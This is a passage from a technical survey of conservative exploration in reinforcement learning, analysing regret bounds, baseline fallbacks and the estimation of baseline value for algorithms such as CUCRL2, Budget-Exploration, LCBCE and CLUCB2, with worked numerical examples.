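The constant Υ comes from the pessimistic evaluation. UCRL2 needs only optimistic values, and optimistic planning can use the quickest route out of a bad state, so D limits the span. A pessimistic evaluation has to follow the given policy, which may take very long to leave a bad state. Υ is finite only if every policy eventually reaches every state from every other, so Garcelon and colleagues assume that the MDP is ergodic, which guarantees this. For each pair of states, UCRL2 needs only one policy that gets from the first to the second. The conservative algorithm doesn't need Υ as an input, because it computes each span itself. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether ergodicity and Υ are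 unavoidable in conservative exploration without restarts.

### The finite-horizon version

For problems that restart, Garcelon and colleagues add the same kind of test to UCBVI. The algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on a policy's value by subtracting the exploration bonus that UCBVI would add. The test has no span terms because every episode starts afresh, and a fallback always adds κ = αV_b.

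The number of fallbacks is then much smaller. Suppose the learner has played N exploratory episodes. If it could evaluate them exactly and they were all optimal, each would add κ + Δ_0 to the budget. Its uncertainty about them costs at most about c√N in total, where c depends on S, A, H and logarithms. At the last fallback the test failed, so the savings from fallbacks had not covered the difference:

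κ · (number of fallbacks) ≤ c√N − (κ + Δ_0)N ≤ c²/(4(κ + Δ_0)).

The expression in the middle rises and then falls as N grows, so it has a maximum that doesn't depend on how long the learner has been running. With the value of c from the proof, the number of fallbacks is of order S²AH⁵/(κ(κ + Δ_0)), times the square of a logarithm. (This last factor is described in the main text as "simply logarithmic", but the appendix has the square.) Each fallback adds Δ_0 to the regret. The original proposition omits the factor Δ_0, but Yang and colleagues include it when they compare this bound with their own, which depends less heavily on S and H.

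As written, the finite-horizon algorithm adds an episode to its data only if it did not play the baseline in that episode. CUCRL2 has no such restriction, and the finite-horizon algorithm's confidence intervals would still be valid without it. The restriction probably makes little difference to the order of the bound, but in practice it discards what the learner observed while playing the baseline.

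### Experiments

Each month, the shop in the inventory problem pays 4 for placing an order, 2 for each item ordered and 1 for each item in storage, and takes in 8 for each item sold. The baseline restocks to four items whenever stock falls below four. It earns 94% as much as the best policy, so a learner that never explored would have a regret of 2,660 after 70,000 steps.

Averaged over 100 runs, CUCRL2's regret at first grows as fast as the baseline's, because the learner is playing the baseline. The learner then begins to mix in optimistic policies and eventually behaves like UCRL2, which happens sooner when α is larger. UCRL2 itself reaches that stage sooner than any of the conservative versions, but it violates the constraint early on.

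The experiment is a weaker test of the theorem than it seems. The first reason is that the learner re-evaluates all its past policies with the latest data at the start of every phase, whereas the theorem's algorithm fixes each policy's pessimistic gain at the value it had when the learner chose it. Re-evaluation is safe because the newer bounds are just as valid, but it invalidates the regret proof, which requires each estimate to be independent of later events. It may also make a large difference in practice, as it did in Cheng's experiment with a linear bandit.

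The inventory problem isn't ergodic either. Under a policy that never orders, the stock runs out and stays at zero, so Υ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. CUCRL2 worked anyway, which suggests that the ergodicity assumption is stronger than the algorithm needs.

The meaning of α also depends on how Garcelon and colleagues scale the rewards. A month can end in a loss. For example, an empty shop that orders six items and sells none loses 22. They rescale all rewards in the experiments to lie between 0 and 1, so a rescaled reward of 0 corresponds to a loss. Giving up 10% of the rescaled return therefore means giving up more than 10% of the profit.

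The appendix adds a harder problem with 121 states and four actions: maintaining a system whose components wear out together and share the load. The baseline replaces components once they reach a certain level of wear, but takes a random action 30% of the time. It earns 0.82 per step, against 0.89 for the best policy. After 140,000 steps, the baseline has earned 114,800, and at α = 0.001 the constraint allows the learner to be only about 115 behind. UCRL2 violated the constraint 53% of the time up to that point and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 explored more slowly and never violated the constraint.

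The test of the finite-horizon version uses a small gridworld and α = 0.05. The learner has ten steps to reach a goal with a reward of 10. Each step gives a reward of −2, and falling into a pit gives −20. The baseline takes a path around the pit. Plain UCBVI violated the constraint 83% of the time in the first 300 of 3,000 episodes. In all three problems, ordinary optimistic algorithms spend much of the early run below the required minimum, even when the baseline is far from perfect.

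### Later work on the ergodicity assumption

No later work appears to have removed Υ or the ergodicity assumption from conservative exploration without restarts. Most later work is on episodic problems, where neither is needed, including the sharper bounds of Yang and colleagues and the stricter constraint of *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still assumes an ergodic MDP. It also assumes that under any policy, getting from any state to any other takes at most half an episode on average. Its proof uses this to show that its fallback policy reaches a given state within three quarters of an episode with probability at least one third.

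For learners without a constraint, *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) replaced the diameter with the span, sp, of the best policy's bias. Its algorithm has regret of order √(sp · SAT), the best possible, and doesn't require the span in advance. This improves the part of CUCRL2's regret that comes from UCRL2, but not the part that comes from fallbacks, because there the learner has to evaluate policies that may be far from the best.

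Researchers studying constrained MDPs face a similar obstacle when they try to replace ergodicity with a weaker condition. An MDP is weakly communicating if, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good, each state can reach every other under some policy. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, explain that this case is hard because no single bound covers the bias spans of all policies, and it is unclear how to estimate a given policy's bias accurately. They avoid the problem by dividing the run into fixed-length intervals and planning for each as if it were an episode. Their efficient algorithm has regret and total constraint violation of order T^(2/3), the rate that the monograph *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) also gives. In May 2026, Yu, Baek and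 Lee reached the same rate for MDPs with a linear structure in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) then reduced both quantities to order √T with an efficient algorithm. The algorithm adds the violation so far to the state, much as a conservative learner tracks its budget, and penalises further violations more heavily as the total grows. But its guarantee allows a total violation of order √T and applies only to the end of the run. For a constraint relative to a baseline, this guarantee adds nothing, because an unconstrained learner with √T regret against the best policy also can't end up more than about √T behind the baseline.

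A result on offline learning comes closer to what CUCRL2 needs. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) also uses pessimistic value iteration, but its guarantee depends on the bias span and hitting radius of the one policy it compares against, rather than on a worst case over all policies, so pessimism doesn't in itself require Υ. A policy's hitting radius is the longest average time it takes to reach some central state. In the inventory problem, the policy that never orders has a finite hitting radius because it soon reaches zero stock, even though Υ is infinite.

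Two obstacles remain before a conservative learner could use this. First, Zurek and colleagues prove that the data must include states that the policy passes through only on its way to its usual ones, however much other data there is. A baseline that has already reached its usual states may never visit such states. Second, the learner also has to evaluate whichever policy currently looks most promising. In a weakly communicating MDP, that policy may get stuck in either of two separate parts with different gains, and then no finite span describes the difference between starting in one and starting in the other.

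Some assumption about recovery is necessary. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. If a conservative learner's baseline avoids both actions, the learner can never risk trying either, because a permanent loss would eventually exhaust any finite budget.

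Plaut and colleagues get around this by letting the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states. They assume that what the learner finds out in one state carries over to similar ones. Its average regret against the mentor then approaches zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help, even when some mistakes are irreversible. A baseline policy could play part of the mentor's role, since it also provides an acceptable action in every state. But the mentor in this model may be as good as the best policy, whereas a conservative learner is meant to do better than its baseline, which requires trying actions it hasn't been shown.

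## How much regret the constraint costs

In problems that restart, the number of fallbacks has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the learner runs. Yang and colleagues showed this for a class of conservative learners, and showed that the limit depends on how hard the problem is without the constraint. The learning constant ξ measures this difficulty, since an unconstrained learner's regret over n rounds is about ξ√n. In a bandit with K alternatives, ξ² is K multiplied by constants and logarithms. For the four alternatives in the running example, ξ² = 40 is a convenient value.

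### A shortfall that rises and then falls

The reasoning is the same as for episodes. Call a round exploratory if the learner plays something other than the baseline. The best policy would gain Δ_0 + κ on the required minimum each time, and the learner falls behind this by the amount of its regret. After n exploratory rounds, its shortfall is therefore at most about

ξ√n − n(Δ_0 + κ).

The shortfall peaks after ξ²/(4(Δ_0 + κ)²) exploratory rounds, at ξ²/(4(Δ_0 + κ)).

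The learner covers this shortfall by playing the baseline, which adds κ to the exploration budget each time and costs Δ_0 in regret. This gives

baseline plays ≈ ξ²/(4κ(κ + Δ_0)),

extra regret ≈ Δ_0ξ²/(4κ(κ + Δ_0)).

Neither depends on the length of the run. The table shows both for V_b = 0.5, Δ_0 = 0.1 and ξ² = 40.

| α | κ | Exploratory rounds at the peak | Largest shortfall | Baseline plays | Extra regret |
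|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 444 | 67 | 1,330 | 133 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 907 | 95 | 19,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 990 | 99.5 | 199,000 | 19,900 |

The largest shortfall hardly changes as α shrinks, and it always stays below ξ²/(4Δ_0) = 100. A strict constraint adds a lot of regret because the learner is slow to build up the surplus return it needs to explore.

When κ is far below Δ_0, the extra regret is about ξ²/(4κ), so a constraint ten times as strict adds ten times as much regret. When κ is far above Δ_0, the extra regret is about Δ_0ξ²/(4κ²), so halving κ quadruples it. In the running example, κ equals Δ_0 at α = 0.2, so every row of the table is on the side where the extra regret scales roughly as 1/κ.

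These figures assume the run is long enough. In a run of 10,000 rounds with α = 0.01, a learner that builds up a margin above the constraint before exploring never gets to explore, and its regret is 1,000, the same as the baseline's. A learner that tests each trial separately can start sooner, but it can't explore much, because over n rounds the constraint permits a total loss equal to αn rounds of the baseline's return. For α = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is only ten rounds of return.

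As a run gets longer, the extra regret becomes small compared with ordinary regret, but this can take many rounds. With ξ² = 40, ordinary regret reaches 1,900 after about 91,000 rounds and 19,900 after about ten million.

The original analysis of BudgetFirst missed the peak. Saving for the whole run takes ξ√n/κ baseline plays, or about 126,000 for a million rounds at α = 0.1. The budget argument gives 1,330. By the end of a million exploratory rounds the learner's regret may have reached 6,300, but n(Δ_0 + κ) has grown to 150,000, so the learner has long since stopped needing its savings. (The appendix of Yang and colleagues prints the position of the peak upside down, as (Δ_0 + κ)²/K instead of K/(Δ_0 + κ)².)

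The peak comes after a fixed number of rounds, so even the logarithm hidden in ξ need not depend on the length of the run. Du and colleagues also obtain an extra regret that does not depend on the horizon when the constraint applies to the rewards actually received.

The constraint adds a term to the regret rather than multiplying it, because the best policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. When the limit is on a separate cost signal, the best safe policy often lies right at the limit, and the learner has to stay below it for as long as it is uncertain. For bandits with such limits in every round, *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* proves a lower bound on regret in which the strictness of the constraint multiplies √n.

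### Why no learner can avoid the cost

Yang and colleagues use the same calculation to prove a lower bound. It has three premises:

1. Without the constraint, every learner faces some problem on which its regret over n rounds is at least ξ√n, once n is large enough.
2. The learner satisfies the conservative constraint at all times.
3. Playing the baseline reveals nothing about the other policies. The exploratory rounds on their own therefore amount to an unconstrained learner, to which premise 1 applies.

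If the learner plays the baseline at least ξ²/(κ(κ + Δ_0)) times, those plays alone produce the claimed regret, because each adds Δ_0. If it plays the baseline less often, a long enough run must contain enough exploratory rounds to reach the peak. By premises 1 and 3, the regret at that point is at least ξ√n for some problem, so the shortfall is at least ξ²/(4(κ + Δ_0)). By premise 2, the learner must have covered this shortfall with baseline plays, which takes at least ξ²/(4κ(κ + Δ_0)) of them. In the running example, the argument requires a run of about 5,800 rounds at α = 0.1 and 77,000 at α = 0.01.

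The proof is incomplete because it takes the hard problem in premise 1 from existing theory and assumes that its baseline gap is the given Δ_0, which the existing theorems don't guarantee. In a bandit, this looks easy to fix with a family of problems that differ only in which arm is best, so that the best mean is always V_b + Δ_0.

The upper and lower bounds also use very different values of ξ. For four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the constants that Yang and colleagues quote put ξ² at about 0.004 in the lower bound and 2,400 in the upper bound for UCB. At α = 0.1, the extra regret would then be between 0.01 and 7,900. So the theory establishes how the extra regret scales with α and Δ_0, but barely narrows down its actual size.

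The only earlier lower bound was Theorem 9 of Wu and colleagues, which shows that the worst-case regret is at least the larger of K/κ and √(Kn), up to constant factors. With four alternatives, 3,000 rounds and α = 0.01, the learner may lose at most κn = 15 against the default arm. Suppose every alternative is 0.067 worse than the default arm, except that one may instead be 0.067 better. According to the proof, finding out whether one is better takes at least 56 pulls of each alternative. If they are all worse, the learner loses 4 × 56 × 0.067 ≈ 15 on these pulls, which uses up the permitted loss. A learner that stays within the limit therefore can't reliably find the better arm when there is one.

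This bound is nearly equal to the later one in the hard problems used to prove it. It looks stronger because it lacks the factor Δ_0/(κ + Δ_0), but κ is less than 8% of Δ_0 in those problems, so the factor is above 0.9. The later bound also covers baselines that are closer to the best policy.

Theorem 9, however, requires only that the learner satisfy the constraint in expectation in the last round. Letting Zonlex fall below its required revenue until the final day therefore wouldn't improve the worst-case guarantee in a short run. It would in a long run, because an unconstrained learner satisfies a last-round constraint anyway once n exceeds ξ²/(κ + Δ_0)², about 3,600 rounds at α = 0.01.

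### Budget-Exploration and LCBCE

A learner that knows V_b and Δ_0 can build up its budget before it explores. Budget-Exploration, by Yang and colleagues, calculates the number of baseline plays it needs, makes them all at the start, and then runs an unconstrained algorithm with no further safety tests. It is the same as BudgetFirst except that it switches to the unconstrained algorithm much earlier. As printed, it saves a budget of ξ²/(κ + Δ_0), which is four times the peak shortfall. Its regret matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors, so a more elaborate method can't do much better in the worst case.

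The learner relies on the value of ξ that the user supplies. If ξ is twice as large as necessary, the learner plays the baseline four times as often. If ξ is too small, the learner may break the constraint, because no test remains to catch the mistake.

Needing to know Δ_0 is a bigger problem, since Zonlex's manager can't tell in advance how much more another page would earn. Assuming Δ_0 = 0 is safe, since it only makes the calculated shortfall larger, but it raises the number of baseline plays to ξ²/(4κ²). In the running example this is 4,000 at α = 0.1, 400,000 at α = 0.01 and 40 million at α = 0.001. Knowing Δ_0 would divide that number by 3 at α = 0.1 and by 201 at α = 0.001.

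LCBCE ("lower confidence bound for conservative exploration") avoids most of this loss without knowing Δ_0. It extends the safety test of Conservative UCB to other unconstrained algorithms. The learner plays a proposed policy only if its savings from baseline plays cover the certified shortfall. LCBCE works with any algorithm that has regret of about ξ√n and supplies lower confidence bounds on its policies' values, provided these bounds fall below the true values by no more than about ξ√n in total. The certified shortfall is then at most 2ξ√n − n(Δ_0 + κ). The factor of 2 quadruples the peak shortfall, so LCBCE may need 5,300 baseline plays at α = 0.1 and 76,000 at α = 0.01. Assuming Δ_0 = 0 would require slightly fewer in the first case but 400,000 in the second.

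The test is correct in the accompanying text, but the printed pseudocode reverses it and uses αV_b in place of (1 − α)V_b. As printed, each fallback would make the next trial harder, and a learner that starts with lower bounds of zero would never explore.

The method for computing lower bounds in MDPs also needs a correction. It works backwards through the episode and assumes that the learner will take the action with the highest lower bound at each step. The resulting bound applies to that cautious policy, but the learner plays the optimistic one, which may have a lower return. The calculation must use the actions of the policy that the learner will play.

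According to *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, it is not obvious how to do this without losing the best regret rate, because the policy depends on the same data as the estimates. The paper's algorithm, StepMix, does so under a stricter constraint, adding regret of order SAH³Δ_0/κ². This added regret is (κ + Δ_0)/κ times the lower bound, so the two are close when the baseline is nearly optimal or the constraint is loose. In the running example, the ratio is 3 at α = 0.1 and 201 at α = 0.001.

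### Rates for bandits and MDPs

The argument uses the unconstrained problem only through ξ, so it can turn known regret bounds into bounds for the conservative problem. The table gives the rates Yang and colleagues obtained, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. F stands for Δ_0/(κ(κ + Δ_0)), and n counts rounds in bandits and episodes in MDPs. In a linear bandit, an option's mean reward is a linear function of d known features. In a low-rank MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features, so the number of states can be unlimited.

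| Setting | Ordinary regret | Extra regret, lower bound | Extra regret, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit | √(Kn) | K · F | K · F |
| Linear bandit | d√n | d² · F | d² · F |
| Tabular MDP | √(SAH³n) | SAH³ · F | SAH³ · F |
| Low-rank MDP | √(d³H⁴n) | d²H³ · F | d³H⁴ · F |

For multi-armed bandits, the upper bound improves on the K/κ of Conservative UCB when κ is large compared with Δ_0. For tabular MDPs, which have a finite number of states and actions, the earlier bound was S²AH⁵ · F. For linear bandits, existing algorithms matched the new lower bound. The table doesn't cover problems that never restart, where the bound for CUCRL2 still contains √n/κ.

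The upper bound for tabular MDPs assumes that the unconstrained algorithm's regret is at most ξ√n for every n, including small n. Yang and colleagues use a version of UCBVI as the unconstrained algorithm. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that UCBVI's bound also has a term of order S²AH³, which matters until the number of episodes reaches about S³AH³.

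The S²AH³ term does not grow with n, so it hardly affects regret over a long run. But it does affect the exploration budget, because the learner must be able to offset its losses early on. Adding the term to the peak shortfall requires another S²AH³/κ baseline plays. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is more than the original number of baseline plays whenever S exceeds 1/(4(κ + Δ_0)), which is true with two states if κ + Δ_0 is 0.15.

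Zhang and colleagues removed the term altogether. Their algorithm, a modified Monotonic Value Propagation, has regret of order √(SAH³n) from the first episode. Budget-Exploration can use it as the unconstrained algorithm, which makes the upper bound in the table valid up to logarithms. The logarithms are large, though. Their regret bound contains the square root of log⁵(SAHn/δ), which is squared in the extra regret. If SAHn/δ is a million, log⁵(SAHn/δ) is about 500,000.

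For low-rank MDPs, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, whose ordinary regret is of order √(d²H³n). This matches the lower bound, but only when n is large, so replacing d³H⁴ with d²H³ in the last column would require the same kind of check on the early episodes.

### Very strict constraints and nearly optimal baselines

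Wu and colleagues also consider a constraint that becomes stricter as the planned run gets longer, with α = n^(−a) for some a between 0 and 1. The worst-case penalty then grows like n^a. At a = 1/2, which means α = 0.001 for a million rounds, the penalty is of the same order as ordinary regret. With the numbers used above, it would still make up about three quarters of the total, 19,900 against 6,300 for ordinary regret. If α shrinks as fast as 1/n, the total permitted loss stays constant and the learner can hardly explore.

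They expect the penalty to be smaller when the default arm is nearly optimal, because each default play then adds little regret. If the default arm's gap Δ_0 is about n^(−b₀) and the smallest positive gap among the alternatives is about n^(−b), they estimate the penalty at n^(a + min{0, b − b₀}).

This doesn't follow from their theorem. The sum in its penalty term includes the best alternative, whose ratio Δ_0/max{Δ_i, Δ_0 − Δ_i} is always 1 because its gap Δ_i is zero. So the penalty stays of order n^a however close the default arm is to the best. The learner needs many pulls of an arm to prove that it is better than the default when the difference is small.

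Their proof contains a better bound for this arm. Its debt before the samples show that it is good enough is at most L/(4(κ + Δ_0)), where L is the logarithmic term in the confidence intervals. This is the peak from the budget argument with ξ² = L. So a nearly optimal baseline does reduce the extra regret, but only if Δ_0 is small compared with κ. The next table shows the extra regret from the general formula, again with V_b = 0.5 and ξ² = 40.

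| Baseline gap Δ_0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 133 | 1,900 | 19,900 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 1,330 | 19,000 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 330 | 13,300 |

Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.001 removes almost all of the regret the constraint adds at α = 0.1, but only a third of it at α = 0.001. The regret of 13,300 in the last row would take 13.3 million baseline plays to build up, though, and never exploring in a run of a million rounds would add only 1,000. A very strict constraint may keep the learner from ever improving on a nearly optimal baseline, but the learner then has little to gain.

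### When playing the baseline teaches something

Premise 3 of the lower bound is reasonable for a single default arm but often false in an MDP, where every baseline episode provides data on rewards and transitions. Yang and colleagues exclude such data by treating the baseline in an MDP as an option that yields a return of V_b and ends the episode immediately. LCBCE likewise passes no data from fallbacks to the unconstrained algorithm.

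The difference is greatest when the baseline has coverage, meaning it tries every option with positive probability. Suppose Zonlex already shows its current page to 80% of visitors and each of the four alternatives to 5%. This baseline earns 0.49 per round, so Δ_0 is 0.11. After 8,000 rounds the learner has about 400 observations of each alternative. If rewards are about as noisy as a standard normal variable, the standard error of each average is 0.05, which is usually enough to tell the 0.6 page from the 0.4 pages. Until then the learner has only followed the baseline, so its regret is 880 regardless of α. Coverage therefore limits the regret that a strict constraint can cause, whereas the lower bound grows without limit as α approaches zero.

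Recent work on additive protection, which caps the total loss relative to the baseline at a fixed amount rather than a fraction of the baseline's return, relies on coverage in the same way. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) assumes that the baseline plays every action with probability at least δ. The learner's expected total loss relative to the baseline is then at most 1, and its regret is of order √n/δ even when an opponent chooses the costs.

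*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to problems in which each action combines several arms, such as the links of a network route. The baseline has to use every link with probability at least δ, but may never have taken the best route. The paper's algorithm, DUET, mixes a learner with the baseline and gives the learner more weight as evidence of improvement accumulates. The expected loss against the baseline grows only like log n. If losses come from a fixed distribution and one action is best by a margin Δ, regret is of order log⁴(n)/(δΔ).

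Hu and colleagues prove that, without coverage, keeping the loss against the baseline logarithmic can force regret of order n/log n. The budget argument gives the same order, because a total loss of log n over n rounds corresponds to κ = log n/n, and the regret a very strict constraint adds is proportional to 1/κ.

Coverage helps less when δ is small, because the learner then waits a long time for data on rarely tried options. There still seems to be no bound showing how coverage changes the regret that the fractional constraint adds in MDPs.

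### Worst-case rates and measured costs

The bound ξ√n describes the hardest problem for each n, and most problems are easier. In the running example, the means of the four alternatives average 0.45, which is the required minimum at α = 0.1. A learner that plays them equally often therefore has no true shortfall, although the formula allows for one of 67. At α = 0.01, its shortfall would be about 41 after 907 exploratory rounds, less than half of the 95 in the table.

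When the gaps between options are fixed, an optimistic learner's regret eventually grows like log n instead of √n. If that regret is at most G log n for some constant G, the shortfall peaks at about G · log(G/(Δ_0 + κ)), and the extra regret grows roughly like 1/κ even when κ is far above Δ_0. Yang and colleagues leave such bounds as an open question. One difficulty is that G depends on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know, so it can't calculate in advance how much to save.

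A learner that relies on lower confidence bounds certifies a return that is about √n too low, even for n pulls of the best arm. It may therefore have to cover a certified shortfall of that order, although its actual regret grows only logarithmically.

*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies logarithmic regret in linear MDPs without a baseline constraint. Its lower bound uses pairs of problems that differ only in whether one action is slightly better or worse than another. In at least one problem of each pair, the learner must choose the wrong action a number of times proportional to log n/Δ_min², where Δ_min is the smallest gap. The learner therefore can't avoid losses that grow logarithmically, even without a constraint.

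In another experiment by Deb and colleagues, the conservative learner had 2.69 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, and always choosing the baseline led to 2.47 times the regret of the conservative learner. The unconstrained learner's cumulative score began at 0.862 of the baseline's and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds. The extra regret arose mainly in settings where the unconstrained learner broke the constraint, which is consistent with the budget argument. But the conservative learner's score never fell below 1.014 times the baseline's, so it incurred the extra regret without using any of the loss the constraint allowed.

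## Knowing or estimating what the baseline is worth

The required minimum, (1 − α) · t · V_b, depends on the baseline's value, V_b. Most conservative algorithms treat V_b as known because the baseline has been in use for a long time. But even a long history gives only an estimate, and the constraint can be sensitive to small errors in that estimate.

### What an error in V_b does

Suppose V_b is 0.5, Zonlex estimates it at 0.48, and α is 0.05. The algorithm then enforces a floor of 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.456 per round instead of the correct 0.475. A learner that rarely falls back to the baseline could lose 0.044 per round, or 8.8% of the baseline's true return, even though its loss relative to the estimate is at most 5%.

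Underestimating V_b by e adds (1 − α)e to the permitted loss per round, so the error has to be small compared with κ, not just with V_b. At α = 0.01, the same error of 0.02 raises the permitted loss from 1% to 5%.

Estimating the baseline's value takes a lot of data. If rewards have a standard deviation of about 1, an estimate from 10,000 rounds is accurate to about 0.02, at two standard errors. Reducing the error to a tenth of κ takes 640,000 rounds at α = 0.05 and 16 million at α = 0.01.

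Overestimating V_b doesn't risk violating the constraint, but it causes needless fallbacks. If Zonlex believes V_b is 0.52, the floor rises to 0.494, which allows a loss of only 1.2%. With Δ_0 = 0.1 and ξ² = 40, as in the earlier budget argument, the number of fallbacks rises from 3,200 to about 3,630.

The damage is much worse if the overestimate exceeds Δ_0. Conservative UCB uses the assumed value as the upper end of the default arm's interval. If the best alternative earns 0.51 and the default arm's assumed value is 0.52, every alternative's upper end eventually falls below 0.52, and the learner plays only the default arm from then on. It never corrects the mistake, because it ignores the default arm's rewards when V_b is treated as known.

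### Learning V_b while exploring

Wu and colleagues also give a version of Conservative UCB that does not need V_b in advance. It keeps a confidence interval for the default arm, as it does for the other arms, and changes the safety test.

V_b appears in the budget twice. The learner gets credit for its past default plays, and it owes (1 − α)V_b for every round. A cautious approach would use the lower end of the interval for the credit and the upper end for the debt. But both contain the same unknown number, so the learner can combine them first. If it has played the default arm N_0 times before round t, the two terms add up to

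[N_0 − (1 − α)t] · V_b.

The test replaces V_b in this expression with its upper confidence bound and, as before, adds the lower bounds for the alternatives. The sign of the bracket explains why one bound on V_b is enough.

- If it is negative, a larger V_b makes the budget smaller, so the upper bound is the pessimistic choice.
- If it is zero or positive, the default plays alone have already earned at least (1 − α)tV_b. The constraint holds whatever V_b is, because the other arms' mean rewards are not negative.

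The same reasoning explains why an overestimate of V_b is safe.

Combining the terms makes the deduction for uncertainty much smaller. Suppose α = 0.1 and the learner has played the default arm 1,000 times by round 2,000. With the confidence margin used earlier, the default arm's interval extends about 0.25 to either side of the observed average. Separate bounds would deduct 0.25 for each of the 1,000 credits and each of the 1,800 debts (0.9 × 2,000), a total of 700. The combined test deducts 0.25 only for each of the 800 debts left after subtracting the credits, a total of 200.

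Not knowing V_b doesn't delay the learner's first trial. After nine default plays at α = 0.1, the bracketed term for round ten is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the test passes.

Theorem 5 of Wu and colleagues gives nearly the same regret bound as before. The constant in the penalty rises from 6 to 7, and the sum for ordinary UCB regret gains a term of 4L/Δ_0 + Δ_0 for the default arm, which the learner now has to evaluate like any other. The bound grows only slightly because the learner also measures V_b each time it falls back on the default arm. The proof considers two cases. If the learner has played the default arm at most about 4L/Δ_0² times, those plays add no more regret than the new term. If it has played the arm more often, the upper bound on V_b is too high by at most Δ_0/2, so the best arm's return still exceeds the minimum computed from that upper bound.

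As in the proof of Theorem 2, one step includes the confidence margin once when it should include it twice. With this corrected, the second case needs about 16L/Δ_0² default plays, which raises the constants in the bound but doesn't change its form.

### Baselines whose value changes

A baseline's expected reward can change with the context. An advertising policy, for example, may earn more from some visitors than from others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies this case using a linear bandit in which each action's features can change from round to round, while the unknown parameter vector θ that weights them stays fixed.

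Their main algorithm, CLUCB, requires the baseline's expected reward in every round. A second version, CLUCB2, estimates it from all the data, including the fallback rounds. Its test compares two quantities:

1. The lowest plausible return from all the exploratory actions, including the new candidate, plus α times the lowest plausible return from the fallback rounds.
2. The highest plausible return the baseline would have earned in the exploratory rounds and the current one, multiplied by 1 − α.

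If the first is at least as large as the second, the learner plays the candidate. As in the bandit test, fallback rounds count only for their surplus, because the rest of their return cancels against the required minimum. CLUCB2 still needs a known positive lower bound on the baseline's expected reward, so that every fallback adds to the certified budget even while θ is very uncertain.

CLUCB2's test is more pessimistic than it has to be, because it picks the worst θ separately for the learner's return and for the requirement, although the same θ determines both. Suppose all actions share a component of reward that the learner knows only to within 0.1, and α = 0.05. For each exploratory round, CLUCB2 deducts 0.1 from the learner's return and adds 0.095 to the requirement, a total of 0.195. It would be just as safe to use the single θ that minimizes the return minus the requirement. The shared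 component would then mostly cancel, reducing the total to 0.005.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove a regret bound for CLUCB2 that grows at the same rate as CLUCB's. The part due to the constraint still doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it is proportional to 1/κ² instead of 1/(κ(κ + Δ_0)). In the running example, that makes it 3 times as large at α = 0.1 and 21 times as large at α = 0.01. Their simulations cover only CLUCB, which is given the baseline's rewards, so they don't show how much of this difference appears in the actual regret.

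In a linear model, changing contexts differ from drift because θ stays fixed, so old data remain valid however much the baseline's reward varies. Wu and colleagues likewise keep the default arm's reward constant and known, even in a variant where an adversary chooses every other arm's reward.

If the baseline's value drifts, an average over all past data lags behind it. Suppose the default arm earns 0.5 for its first 100,000 plays and then 0.6. After 1,000 more plays, the overall average is still 0.501, and the upper confidence bound is about 0.53. At α = 0.05, the learner would then use a floor of about 0.50 for new rounds, when the correct one is 0.57. If the baseline's value falls instead, the floor is too high and the learner is unnecessarily cautious.

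A company could protect itself by keeping a small share of its traffic on the baseline and estimating V_b from only recent data. In the running example, a permanent 1% share would add 1,000 to the regret over a million rounds. This is modest compared with the ordinary regret of about 6,300, but the added regret would keep growing for as long as the company kept the share.

### Estimating the baseline in an MDP

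In CUCRL2, Garcelon and colleagues use the baseline's gain g_b on both sides of the safety test, so an uncertain gain creates the same problem as an uncertain V_b. The learner can evaluate the baseline in its set of plausible MDPs, as it would any other policy. The most direct method is to set the required minimum using the most favourable MDP and credit the fallback phases using the least favourable one.

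This is safe but very pessimistic, because it assumes that the same policy is both better and worse than it is. In the inventory problem, the baseline's gain is 0.565. If the learner's interval for it is 0.565 ± 0.01, then at α = 0.01 the required minimum is 0.99 × 0.575 = 0.569 per step, and a fallback step earns a credit of only 0.555. Playing the baseline therefore lowers the certified budget by 0.014 per step, although the true budget rises by 0.006 per step in the long run. Playing the baseline can't raise the certified budget until the interval around g_b is narrower than about κ.

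Fallbacks reduce the width because CUCRL2 adds the baseline's transitions to its model. But the width shrinks only as 1/√t, so reaching κ takes on the order of 1/κ² steps, or about 31,000 here, ignoring constant factors.

The cancellation from the bandit test would help here too. Each fallback step adds αg_b to the budget, whatever g_b is, and the learner can safely count this as α × 0.555. It would then use the optimistic value only for exploratory steps, though the allowances for the bias spans would remain.

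### Baselines known only from logged data

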